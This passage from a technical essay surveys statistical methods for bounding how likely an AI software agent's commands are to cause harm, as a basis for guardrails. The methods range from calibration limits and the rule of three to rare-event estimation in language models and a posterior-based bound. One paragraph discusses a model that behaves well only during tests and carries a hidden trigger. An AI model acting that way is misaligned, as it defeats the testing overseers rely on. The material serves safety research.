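Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks whether any method can bound the harm probability of a single case without assuming anything about how harm depends on the case. The method receives n labelled cases and one new case, all drawn independently from the same source, and returns an interval. It must satisfy

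P(the new case's harm probability lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − δ

for every possible distribution of cases and outcomes.

This requirement is fairly lenient because the probability is an average over new cases. The interval may fail for every command of some rare kind, as long as it fails for no more than a share δ of all commands. A stricter rule would require the same success rate for each case separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) examines that rule for prediction sets, which are sets of outcomes meant to contain the one that occurs. With δ = 5%, a method that satisfied the rule under every distribution would have to include "harm" in its set at least 95% of the time, even for the safest command. Prediction sets can easily satisfy the lenient rule, but they can still be useless. Since 97.5% of the recorded commands were harmless, a method that always predicts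 "no harm" would probably pass at the 95% level.

Even the lenient rule is too demanding for harm probabilities. Barber's first theorem concerns distributions without point masses, where no exact case has a positive probability of recurring. For these distributions, an interval that covers the harm probability must also cover the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose every case has a true risk of 50%. With enough data, we would want an interval such as 49% to 51%, but that contains neither 0 nor 1. If δ is 10%, the interval must contain both 0 and 1 at least 80% of the time.

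The proof, which adapts a construction from a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, replaces the real world with one built from a long list. The list contains M commands drawn from the real distribution, each with its outcome, 0 or 1. In the new world, every command is picked at random from this list and always has its listed outcome, so its harm probability is exactly 0 or 1. The method has to work in every world, so here its interval must contain the listed outcome with probability at least 1 − δ.

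But data from the list look just like data from the real world unless a command repeats, and the chance of that is at most n²/M. For 3,000 commands drawn from a list of nine billion, this bound is 0.1%. The method must therefore behave almost identically in the real world and cover the outcome there too. We can make the remaining difference as small as we like by making the list longer.

### How long the interval must be

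When harm is rare, an interval can easily cover the outcome. If every command has a 1% risk, an interval containing only zero covers the outcome 99% of the time. A more general version of the proof is more restrictive, because it allows the numbers on the list to be any random risks that average out to the true one. With a true risk of 1%, one command in 15 could have a risk of 15% on the list and the others no risk. An upper bound of 10% would then fail for one command in 15, or 6.7%, which is more than a δ of 5% allows. If all commands get the same bound, the same argument rules out every bound below 20%.

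A method can lower the average somewhat by varying the bound at random. Barber calculates the shortest average length that any method can achieve when every case has the same harm probability q. For q up to one half and δ below one half, it is

- q/(2δ) if q ≤ δ,
- 1 − δ/(2q) if q > δ.

For q above one half, 1 − q replaces q. If every command has a true risk of 1% and δ is 5%, the average length is at least 0.01/(2 × 0.05) = 0.1. An upper bound U corresponds to the interval from 0 to U, so an assumption-free upper bound must average at least 10%, ten times the true risk. If the true risk is 50% and δ is 10%, the average length is at least 1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.5) = 0.9, so the interval gives almost no information about the risk.

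| True risk of every case | Minimum average length, δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 12% | 58% | 79% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

The formula does not include the number of labelled cases, so the floor is the same for a million commands as for a thousand. The bound can average 1% at δ = 5% only if the true risk is 0.1% or less.

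Barber also gives a method that sorts cases into bins by a model's estimates, counts the harms in each bin and randomises the interval. Its coverage holds however bad the model is, and its average length approaches the floor if the model's estimates converge on the true probabilities. This shows that the formula can't be improved, but the method would make a poor guardrail. With a true risk of 1% everywhere and δ = 5%, the shortest intervals have an upper end drawn at random between 0 and 20%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would randomly let through one command in twenty.

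If the risk varies between commands, a guarantee of average coverage allows the shortest intervals to fail most often for the most dangerous commands. Suppose every command's true risk equalled the frequency observed in its score group (0%, 1% or 12%). By Barber's formula, the average interval length over all 3,000 commands would then be at least about 12%. A method that reached this minimum would fail for about 16% of the high group but under 5% of the middle group.

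### When the same case comes up again

One might object that a computer can represent only finitely many commands, so point masses always exist. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, work out how much this helps. Let M now be the number of distinct cases that account for most of what the agent encounters. If M is much larger than n², almost no case appears twice in the sample and the floor remains. If M is much smaller than n², intervals can shrink as data accumulate, and their shortest possible length is roughly proportional to

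M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

Repetition helps because it distinguishes the two versions of the middle group. When run repeatedly in the same context, a command with a 1% risk each time will sometimes have different outcomes, while one that is certain to destroy data never will. Lee and Barber use the repeated cases to estimate how far a model's predictions are from the true probabilities, and widen all its intervals accordingly. This can work even if most possible cases never appeared in the sample.

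For 3,000 commands, n² is nine million. A command such as "git status" recurs constantly, but a case also includes the command's context: the files on the machine, the state of the backups and the conversation so far. That combination rarely recurs, so M could easily exceed nine million. Even with only 10,000 distinct cases, reducing the ratio above to 1% would take about a million labelled commands.

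The designers could make cases recur by describing them more coarsely. Ten yes-or-no facts about each command allow only 1,024 descriptions. The designers could then bound the harm probability given the description, but this is again an average over all the commands that fit it. Replacing the average with the median, which *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) studies, doesn't help either. The median of a yes-or-no outcome is zero, meaning no harm, whenever the harm probability is below one half, so it is the same for a risk of 0.1% and one of 40%.

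### Continuous scores and binned scores

Calibration is a weaker requirement than a bound on each command, since it concerns only the average over commands with the same estimate. But if a model's scores vary continuously, hardly any two commands share a score, so each average is again over a single command. Gupta and colleagues prove that Barber's argument then applies too. An interval that covers the harm frequency at each score without assumptions must also cover the outcome, and for some distributions its average width is at least 0.5 − δ, or 45 percentage points at δ = 5%.

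This is why Platt and temperature scaling can't guarantee calibration for every source of data. Both change the scores without merging any, so commands with different scores still have different scores afterward. If the corrected estimates were always within a margin ε of the true frequencies, with error probability δ, then adding and subtracting ε would give a valid interval of width 2ε. The margin ε would therefore have to be at least 22.5 percentage points, whatever the size of the calibration set. Beta calibration has the same problem.

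Those numbers come from a distribution that gives every case a 50% risk. Platt scaling may work well on real commands, but its accuracy depends on the true harm rates following the curve that its formula assumes. Binned scores don't need that assumption. The number of groups is finite, so each group gathers more cases as the calibration set grows, and the margin shrinks towards zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend some form of binning as the last step, even after another method has corrected the scores.

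Narrower bins bring the average risk in each bin closer to the risk of a single command, but leave fewer commands in each. A bin needs 299 commands without any harm before its 95% bound falls to 1%. The 3,000 commands could therefore fill at most ten bins that pass the limit, even if none of the commands had caused harm. With 100 bins of 30 commands, even a bin without any harm would have a bound of 9.5%, and the guardrail would block everything.

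### Assumptions that buy a finer bound

One useful assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar harm probabilities. The outcomes of a command's nearest neighbours are then evidence about its own harm probability. Barber notes that if the harm probability changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, averaging over a suitable number of neighbours gives a typical error of about n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to one percentage point requires about a million cases with one feature and 10²⁴ with ten.

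The designers also have to know in advance how smooth the harm probability is. Lee and Barber point out that an interval can't in general adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness and remain valid. Smoothness is plausible for a robot arm that moves a millimetre further than before, but less plausible for shell commands. Deleting "./build" removes a folder of temporary files, while deleting "/build", one character shorter, may remove something else.

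A parametric model assumes much more and needs far less data. Logistic regression, for example, assumes that the log-odds of harm are a weighted sum of the features. If they are, the typical error with d features and n cases is about √(d/n), so an error of one percentage point with ten features requires about 100,000 cases. When the assumption is false, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true probability, and more data will narrow it further without correcting it. A Bayesian model can express richer assumptions through its prior, but its bounds also depend on the prior including a sufficiently accurate world model.

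### Calibration in many overlapping groups

Multicalibration can get closer to the single case without assuming a shape for the harm probability. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect people from unfair predictions. For example, a lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The estimates would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would refuse loans to its creditworthy members.

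The designers first choose a collection of groups, which may overlap. For the software agent, these might be commands that delete files, commands that touch a production server and commands issued without a recent backup. An estimator is multicalibrated with margin ε if, for every group S in the collection and every estimate v,

|average harm probability of the cases in S with estimate v − v| ≤ ε,

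apart from a small share of cases whose combination of group and estimate is too rare to check. So if the margin is 0.2 percentage points, commands with an estimate of 0.8% cause harm between 0.6% and 1% of the time among deletions, and also among commands on production servers. The definition does not cover deletions on production servers unless the designers list them as a group of their own.

To train such an estimator, the algorithm searches for a group and an estimate where the average is wrong, shifts those estimates to correct it, and searches again. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process eventually stops. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration reduces accuracy by almost nothing, but the search can be slow because its worst-case running time grows with the number of groups.

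The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million merely doubles that factor. Small groups are more expensive. In the original theorem, the number of labelled cases is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (ε^5.5 γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how the cost depends on the margin when error is measured by the ECE within groups. About 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For an error of one percentage point, that is roughly a million cases instead of 10,000. On the same measure, the original algorithm's guarantee required about 1/ε⁷, or 10¹⁴. The extra cost appears only when the number of groups grows as the margin shrinks. Five fixed groups divide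 the cases into at most 32 cells, and the designers can simply estimate each cell's average.

Like the ordinary ECE, this measure can hide a large error in a small group, so the designers would need separate bounds for small dangerous groups. But they can't list every possible group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that protecting every subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide.

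### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long called this difficulty the reference class problem. We give a single event a probability by counting how often similar events turned out a certain way, but the event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

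In this version, the totals happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian, and that must be Alfred. If only one Canadian had paid, the totals would not show whether Alfred did.

The same thing happens in medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) cites a comparison in which equally valid models gave divergent predictions of death for heart-attack patients.

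The narrowest class that fits Alfred contains only Alfred, so it cannot provide a useful frequency for estimating his risk. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using a homogeneous class, one that no further division would split into parts with different frequencies. In such a class, the average would be every member's own risk. But *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* points out that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data, because the condition covers all possible divisions.

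Other answers appeal to what probability is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) argues that a physical theory can determine the correct reference class. Each command would then have a true harm probability, but an agent might have no practical way to find it. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not help either. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem arises for practically every interpretation of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain a belief.

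Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a problem to solve. Höltgen argues that a probability is always the output of some prediction method, that different methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, and that we should choose one we expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about. Höltgen proves that if estimates are calibrated on each set of outcomes that matter equally, the total value they predict equals the actual total. For the software agent, this is a reason to check calibration separately for scratch files and customer databases. But Höltgen thinks it is unrealistic to expect calibration across only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, and suggests being more risk-averse in those cases.

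Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics cannot solve the problem for a single case, but argue that it shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Suppose two models fit the records equally well, but one gives each of 600 commands a 0.5% chance of harm and the other gives each a 5% chance. The first predicts 3 harms in total and the second predicts 30, so counting the actual harms will refute at least one model. Roth and colleagues then correct the refuted model's average prediction for those commands, which lowers its squared error, and repeat the comparison until the two models agree almost everywhere. The amount of data needed depends on how closely the models must agree and how many exceptions are allowed, not on how complicated the models are.

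The procedure guarantees only agreement between the models, so it cannot reveal a danger that both miss. It also leaves some disagreements unresolved. If the models differed on only 20 commands, they would predict 0.1 harms and 1 harm, and counting the actual harms could not reliably show which model was more accurate. When such disagreements concern predictions about people, Roth and colleagues suggest using a panel of experts or the more favourable prediction, which is practical because so few people are affected. A guardrail can use the higher harm estimate for the 20 disputed commands and send them to the fallback.

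## Bounding harms too rare to count

So far the risk limit has been 1%, which a group of commands can meet after 299 trials without harm. Some harms need a far lower limit. If an agent runs a million commands a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping a customer database, it will wipe about one database a year. A calibration set of 3,000 commands will almost never contain such a loss, so the designers have to bound its probability without having observed one.

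### The rule of three

If n trials produce no harm, the exact binomial bound U solves (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − U) = ln δ, and for small U the logarithm of 1 − U is almost exactly −U. The bound is therefore

U ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

At δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n, so reaching the same risk limit with 99% confidence takes only about 1.5 times as many trials. Lowering the risk limit tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

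Showing that a risk is below one in a million thus takes about three million harmless trials. One observed harm raises the number to 4.7 million, and a second raises it to 6.3 million. As with the earlier bounds, the designers must decide beforehand how large the test will be and how many harms they will tolerate.

An agent also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true risk is one in two million, half the limit, three million trials will produce 1.5 harms on average, and the chance of seeing none is 22%. For a 90% chance of passing, the true risk must be about 1/28 of the limit.

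### The limits of testing

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined this problem for aviation software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours, so testers would wait an average of over a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

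Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because it would cause failures so rarely.

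Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

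The arithmetic is similar for self-driving cars. About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so by the rule of three a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier. The RAND Corporation published this estimate in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over twelve years to cover that distance.

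Software agents are easier to test, because the designers can run millions of commands on disposable copies of a system. But a person or program must check each outcome, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking often takes longer than running the test. Tests on copies also reveal only the harms that the copies reproduce. For example, testing a copy without a real backup system can't reveal that the backups fail.

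### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the trial results, leaving out anything else the designers know. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that, with few or no failures, assumptions added merely to complete the prior can make the reasoning dangerously unsound. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only a few beliefs, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with these beliefs.

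Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any testing, that an agent's harm probability is at most one in ten million. They want 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million, the risk limit C. The worst prior has only two points. It puts the 90% at exactly one in ten million, because harmless trials would favour any lower value more strongly. It puts the other 10% just above one in a million, where it counts against the claim but harmless trials take longest to rule it out. If θ is the initial confidence and g is one in ten million, the confidence after n harmless trials is

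θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − C)ⁿ].

With θ = 90%, this reaches 95% after about 830,000 trials, compared with three million by the rule of three.

| Initial confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 10 million | Harmless trials needed for 95% confidence in 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the initial belief. Engineers who start 95% confident need no trials, so they should have good reasons for that confidence, such as a record of similar systems. Those who start at 50% need slightly more trials than the rule of three requires, although 95% means something different in each method.

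The worst prior also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives unjustifiably optimistic results. Suppose the engineers have run only 1,000 harmless trials and want to know the average harm probability. The two-point prior above gives about 0.2 in a million. But their stated beliefs also allow the remaining 10% of the prior probability to be near one in a thousand, which raises the average to about 39 in a million. A guardrail that compares the average with its limit would need the higher number.

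Correlated trials weaken both this calculation and the rule of three. If commands come in sessions of 100 that go well or badly together, three million commands amount to 30,000 independent trials, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case by having assessors also state how confident they are that failures cluster.

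Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure in future. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how to use such predictions to release vehicles in stages. A small early fleet limits the damage from any failures, and its safe operation justifies releasing a larger one. After a software update, evidence about the old version applies to the new one only if the engineers can argue that the update made nothing worse.

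### Making the harm more frequent

Importance sampling makes a harm more common during testing and then corrects for the change. The testers weight each observed harm by

probability of the case in normal use / probability of the case in the test.

Dividing the sum of these weights by the total number of trials gives an unbiased estimate of the harm probability in normal use, provided the test can produce every case that could cause harm. Suppose the backup disk is full in one session in 10,000, and one such session in 100 ends in data loss, so the overall risk is one in a million. If the testers fill the disk in half of 10,000 test sessions, they will see about 50 losses. Each loss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, which is one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million sessions to produce as many losses.

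A bound is harder to get than an estimate. The other 5,000 sessions, in which the disk had space, produced no losses, but by the rule of three this shows only that the risk in such sessions is below 600 in a million. To claim a bound near one in a million, the testers have to assume that data loss is practically impossible unless the disk is full.

Another approach splits the harm into more frequent steps and multiplies their probabilities:

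P(loss) = P(wrong folder deleted) × P(no backup, given the deletion) × P(nobody recovers the files, given both).

If each of the three steps happens in 10 of 1,000 trials, the estimate is again one in a million. Giving each step a third of the error probability yields a bound of about 1.9% per step, and the product of the three bounds is about 7 in a million. Without splitting the harm into steps, 3,000 harmless trials would give a bound of 1,000 in a million.

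Trials of each step must start from situations where the earlier steps have already happened. Multiplying the overall rates would assume that the steps are independent, but an agent may well make more mistakes on neglected servers, whose backups are also more likely to be broken. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to systems that run several separately written versions of a program to guard against bugs. Such a system is extremely reliable if the versions fail independently, but nobody can confirm their independence by experiment at such low failure rates. Splitting also misses any loss that bypasses the listed steps, such as an agent overwriting a file instead of deleting a folder.

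### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers can test these methods on small language models because they can run one billions of times to find the true probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token, a word or word fragment, as the most likely to come next. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls.

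Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the token, gave the most accurate estimates. Activation extrapolation instead used the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. One version split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, turning 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

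For a guardrail, the direction of the errors matters too. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Their own method, which splits the event into successively rarer levels of activation, gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but varied more. Recombination performed best when they penalised underestimates heavily. Overestimating is the safer error, but nothing guarantees that any particular estimate from recombination is high enough to serve as a bound.

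Those experiments varied the input and examined a single token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept each request fixed and sampled whole answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The researchers then altered the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the answers to correct for the change. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

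However, rewording a request slightly could change the risk enormously. Llama's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but for a paraphrase it was 28%. A very low bound for one request is therefore weak evidence that other wordings are safe.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. Their main tests estimated how likely a chosen token was to appear anywhere in a text, since they could calculate the true probability precisely. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, 95% of the estimates for a typical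 event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That may be enough to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, but a guardrail would need to allow for the error.

Splitting has brought smaller gains. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a model partway through its answers, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. The copies share the original's weight, so the estimate remains unbiased. In one test, a story opening led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Over 40 runs, one version of the method gave estimates that averaged 12.5 in a million, with a standard deviation of 20.7 in a million. Ordinary sampling would have needed about twice as many samples for the same precision.

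### Forecasting from smaller samples

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, uses the riskiest cases in a sample to estimate how risky the worst cases in a larger sample would be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. For each request, they measured the probability p that the model would give a specific harmful answer. They then fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests, relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the fraction of requests at least that risky.

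According to this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the riskiest one by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the probability is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

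Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An upper bound with δ = 5% must be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts would need a substantial safety margin to serve as one.

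The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as later ones. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates gave reliable forecasts for unseen requests, but they had randomly divided one collection of paraphrases into a test set and a "deployment" set. Real users, especially those trying to get around a guardrail, may ask for things the test didn't include.

### Harms missing from the sample

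An extrapolation can fail even when the source of cases never changes. Suppose an agent often runs a command that deletes everything in a folder named by a variable. In one session in 100,000, the variable is empty and the command wipes the whole disk. A test of 1,000 sessions has a 99% chance of missing this failure, and the ten riskiest sessions in the test may show no sign of it. Extrapolating from the fitted line could then give a negligible risk, although there is a 63% chance of at least one wiped disk over the next 100,000 sessions. The rule of three still holds, because its bound of 0.3% is 300 times the true risk of this failure.

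Importance sampling has the same weakness, and the usual checks may not reveal it. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. They suggest training the altered model to issue delete commands more often, since this harm can't happen without one. But if the agent could also destroy data by overwriting a database, the altered model might almost never do so. The weights of the observed harms would then look stable while the estimate left out most of the risk. Yang and colleagues warn that their measure of stability can't rule this out.

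Liu, Didier and colleagues sampled toxic stories with several methods, then widened the definition of "toxic" and reused the samples to estimate the new probability. Two methods that had concentrated on the original kind of story underestimated it by about 60%. The splitting method, which draws all its text from the unaltered model, was off by 1% to 14%.

Even the rule of three would fail for a model that behaves well only during tests, because the trials would not be a fair sample of its later behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a range of inputs so wide that every situation it might meet in use has at least some small probability, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a search may never find the input that triggers the bad behaviour. They compare this to a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Nobody can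 feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Methods that study a model's activations might estimate the probability in such cases without finding the trigger, although they were less accurate than searching in Wu and Hilton's tests.

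## Bounding harm with a posterior over world models

The bounds so far, whether from counting or simulating harms, require trials that resemble the agent's later work. A software agent rarely provides such trials, because each command it chooses changes the system on which the next one runs. Bengio and colleagues derive a bound that doesn't require them. They assume that one of a list of world models is correct, and that a guardrail can calculate how well each model fits everything the agent has observed.

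### From a committee to a list of world models

The simplest such bound is the highest harm estimate from any model in a set that includes the correct one. This bound becomes less useful as the set grows, because a single model that predicts disaster from every action can block them all. The designers need a way to exclude models that fit the data badly without excluding the correct one.

Bayes' rule provides the weights for this. Each world model starts with a prior weight, which reflects how plausible it seemed before any data, and then

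posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability the model gave to the data.

The symbol ∝ stands for rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1.

For the software agent, one observation might consist of a command and the system's state before and after it. A world model assigns a probability to every sequence of such observations, and a harm estimate to every command in its context. The observations may include the harm itself, for example in a log of lost files. If they don't, a separate specification can give the probability that each resulting state is harmful. The model's harm estimate is then the sum, over all possible next states, of each state's probability times the probability that it is harmful.

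The true harm probability of a command is defined as the correct world model's estimate. This removes the reference class problem by assumption, because the correct model already determines which features of the command matter.

### When the observations are independent

Suppose the observations are independent draws from the same source, as they would be if each test command ran on a fresh copy of the system. Suppose also that the world models are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), that no two make identical predictions, and that the true model has a prior weight above zero. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the true model's posterior weight converges to 1 with probability 1.

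The posterior concentrates on the true model faster when the models' predictions differ more. Each observation multiplies the odds of the true model against a rival by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assigned to that observation. If 0.1% of commands destroy data and a rival model predicts 1%, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.0067 per command on average, so it takes about 1,000 commands to cut the rival's odds by a factor of 1,000.

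To get a bound, the guardrail picks the world model with the largest value of

posterior weight × harm estimate.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some point on, the chosen model's harm estimate is never below the true harm probability. Eventually the true model has a larger weight than any other. The chosen model's product of weight and harm estimate is still at least as large as the true model's, so its harm estimate must be at least as high.

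However, the theorem gives no number of observations after which the bound holds, so the designers can't tell whether they have reached that point.

### Why the true model's weight rarely falls far

When the agent chooses its own commands, the true model's weight may never approach 1. If two models disagree only about the first observation, for example, their relative weights stop changing after it. In this case, Bengio and colleagues rely on a weaker fact, that the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value.

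The proof follows the inverse of that weight, which rises whenever the data count against the truth. For example, suppose the true model and one rival each have a weight of 0.5, so the inverse is 2. The true model gives a 20% chance that the next command prints a warning, and the rival gives 60%. If the warning appears, the true model's weight falls to 0.25 and the inverse rises to 4. If it doesn't, the weight rises to 2/3 and the inverse falls to 1.5. The true model's probabilities are the real ones, so the expected inverse is

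0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2,

exactly where it started.

The same cancellation happens with any number of models. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the inverse by

(weighted average of all the models' probabilities for it) / (true model's probability for it).

To get the expected value of this factor, we multiply it by the true model's probability for each possible observation and add up the results. The true model's probability cancels, which leaves the weighted averages, and these add up to at most 1. The inverse therefore never rises in expectation. (It can fall in expectation if a rival allows observations that the true model rules out.)

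Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how high such a quantity can climb. If it is never negative and starts at W₀, then for any level λ

P(it ever reaches λ) ≤ W₀/λ.

Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If a one-dollar share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, anyone could make a profit on average by buying it and selling at 20 dollars, which contradicts the assumption. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the inequality is "quite tight" in practice, and statisticians rely on it for tests that stay valid no matter when the experiment stops.

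If the true model has a prior weight of w₀, the inverse starts at 1/w₀. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

posterior weight of the true model ≥ δ × w₀.

If the true model has a prior weight of 1% and δ = 5%, the probability that its posterior weight ever falls below 0.05% is at most 5%.

No better general formula is possible. Bengio and colleagues show this with a case in which the true model gives the first observation a probability of δ and a rival gives it 100%. With the numbers above, the observation occurs in 5% of histories and reduces the true model's weight from 1% to about 0.05%. Later evidence can't restore that weight, because the two models agree about everything that follows.

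### The plausible set

The guardrail now ranks the world models by posterior weight and keeps those that pass a cut-off α. A model belongs to the plausible set if

its weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all models ranked above it).

The total in brackets never exceeds 1, so every model with a weight of at least α passes. If α is below δw₀, the true model therefore stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the highest harm estimate in the set can't be lower than the true one:

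harm probability ≤ U = highest harm estimate in the plausible set.

A single δ covers every command the agent ever considers, however the command came up. Unlike the exact binomial bounds, this bound needs no fixed sample size and no division of the error probability among groups. But its failures can last longer than those of a method that is wrong about 5% of commands, which will probably be right about the next one. With δ = 5%, the 5% is a share of possible histories, and in an unlucky history the true model may be missing from the set for as long as the agent runs.

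This bound doesn't contradict Barber's impossibility theorem, because the theorem is about intervals that work for every distribution and this bound only has to work for the world models on the list.

As an example, suppose the software agent proposes to delete a directory and the guardrail has four world models.

| World model | Posterior weight | Harm estimate | Weight divided by running total |
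|---|---|---|---|
| The backup works | 0.70 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| The backup runs late | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.26 |
| The backup often fails | 0.04 | 30% | 0.040 |
| There is no backup | 0.01 | 90% | 0.010 |

The average harm estimate, weighted by the posterior, is 2.2%. The upper bound depends on the cut-off.

| Cut-off α | Models in the plausible set | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | works, runs late | 0.2% |
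| 0.03 | works, runs late, often fails | 30% |
| 0.005 | all four | 90% |

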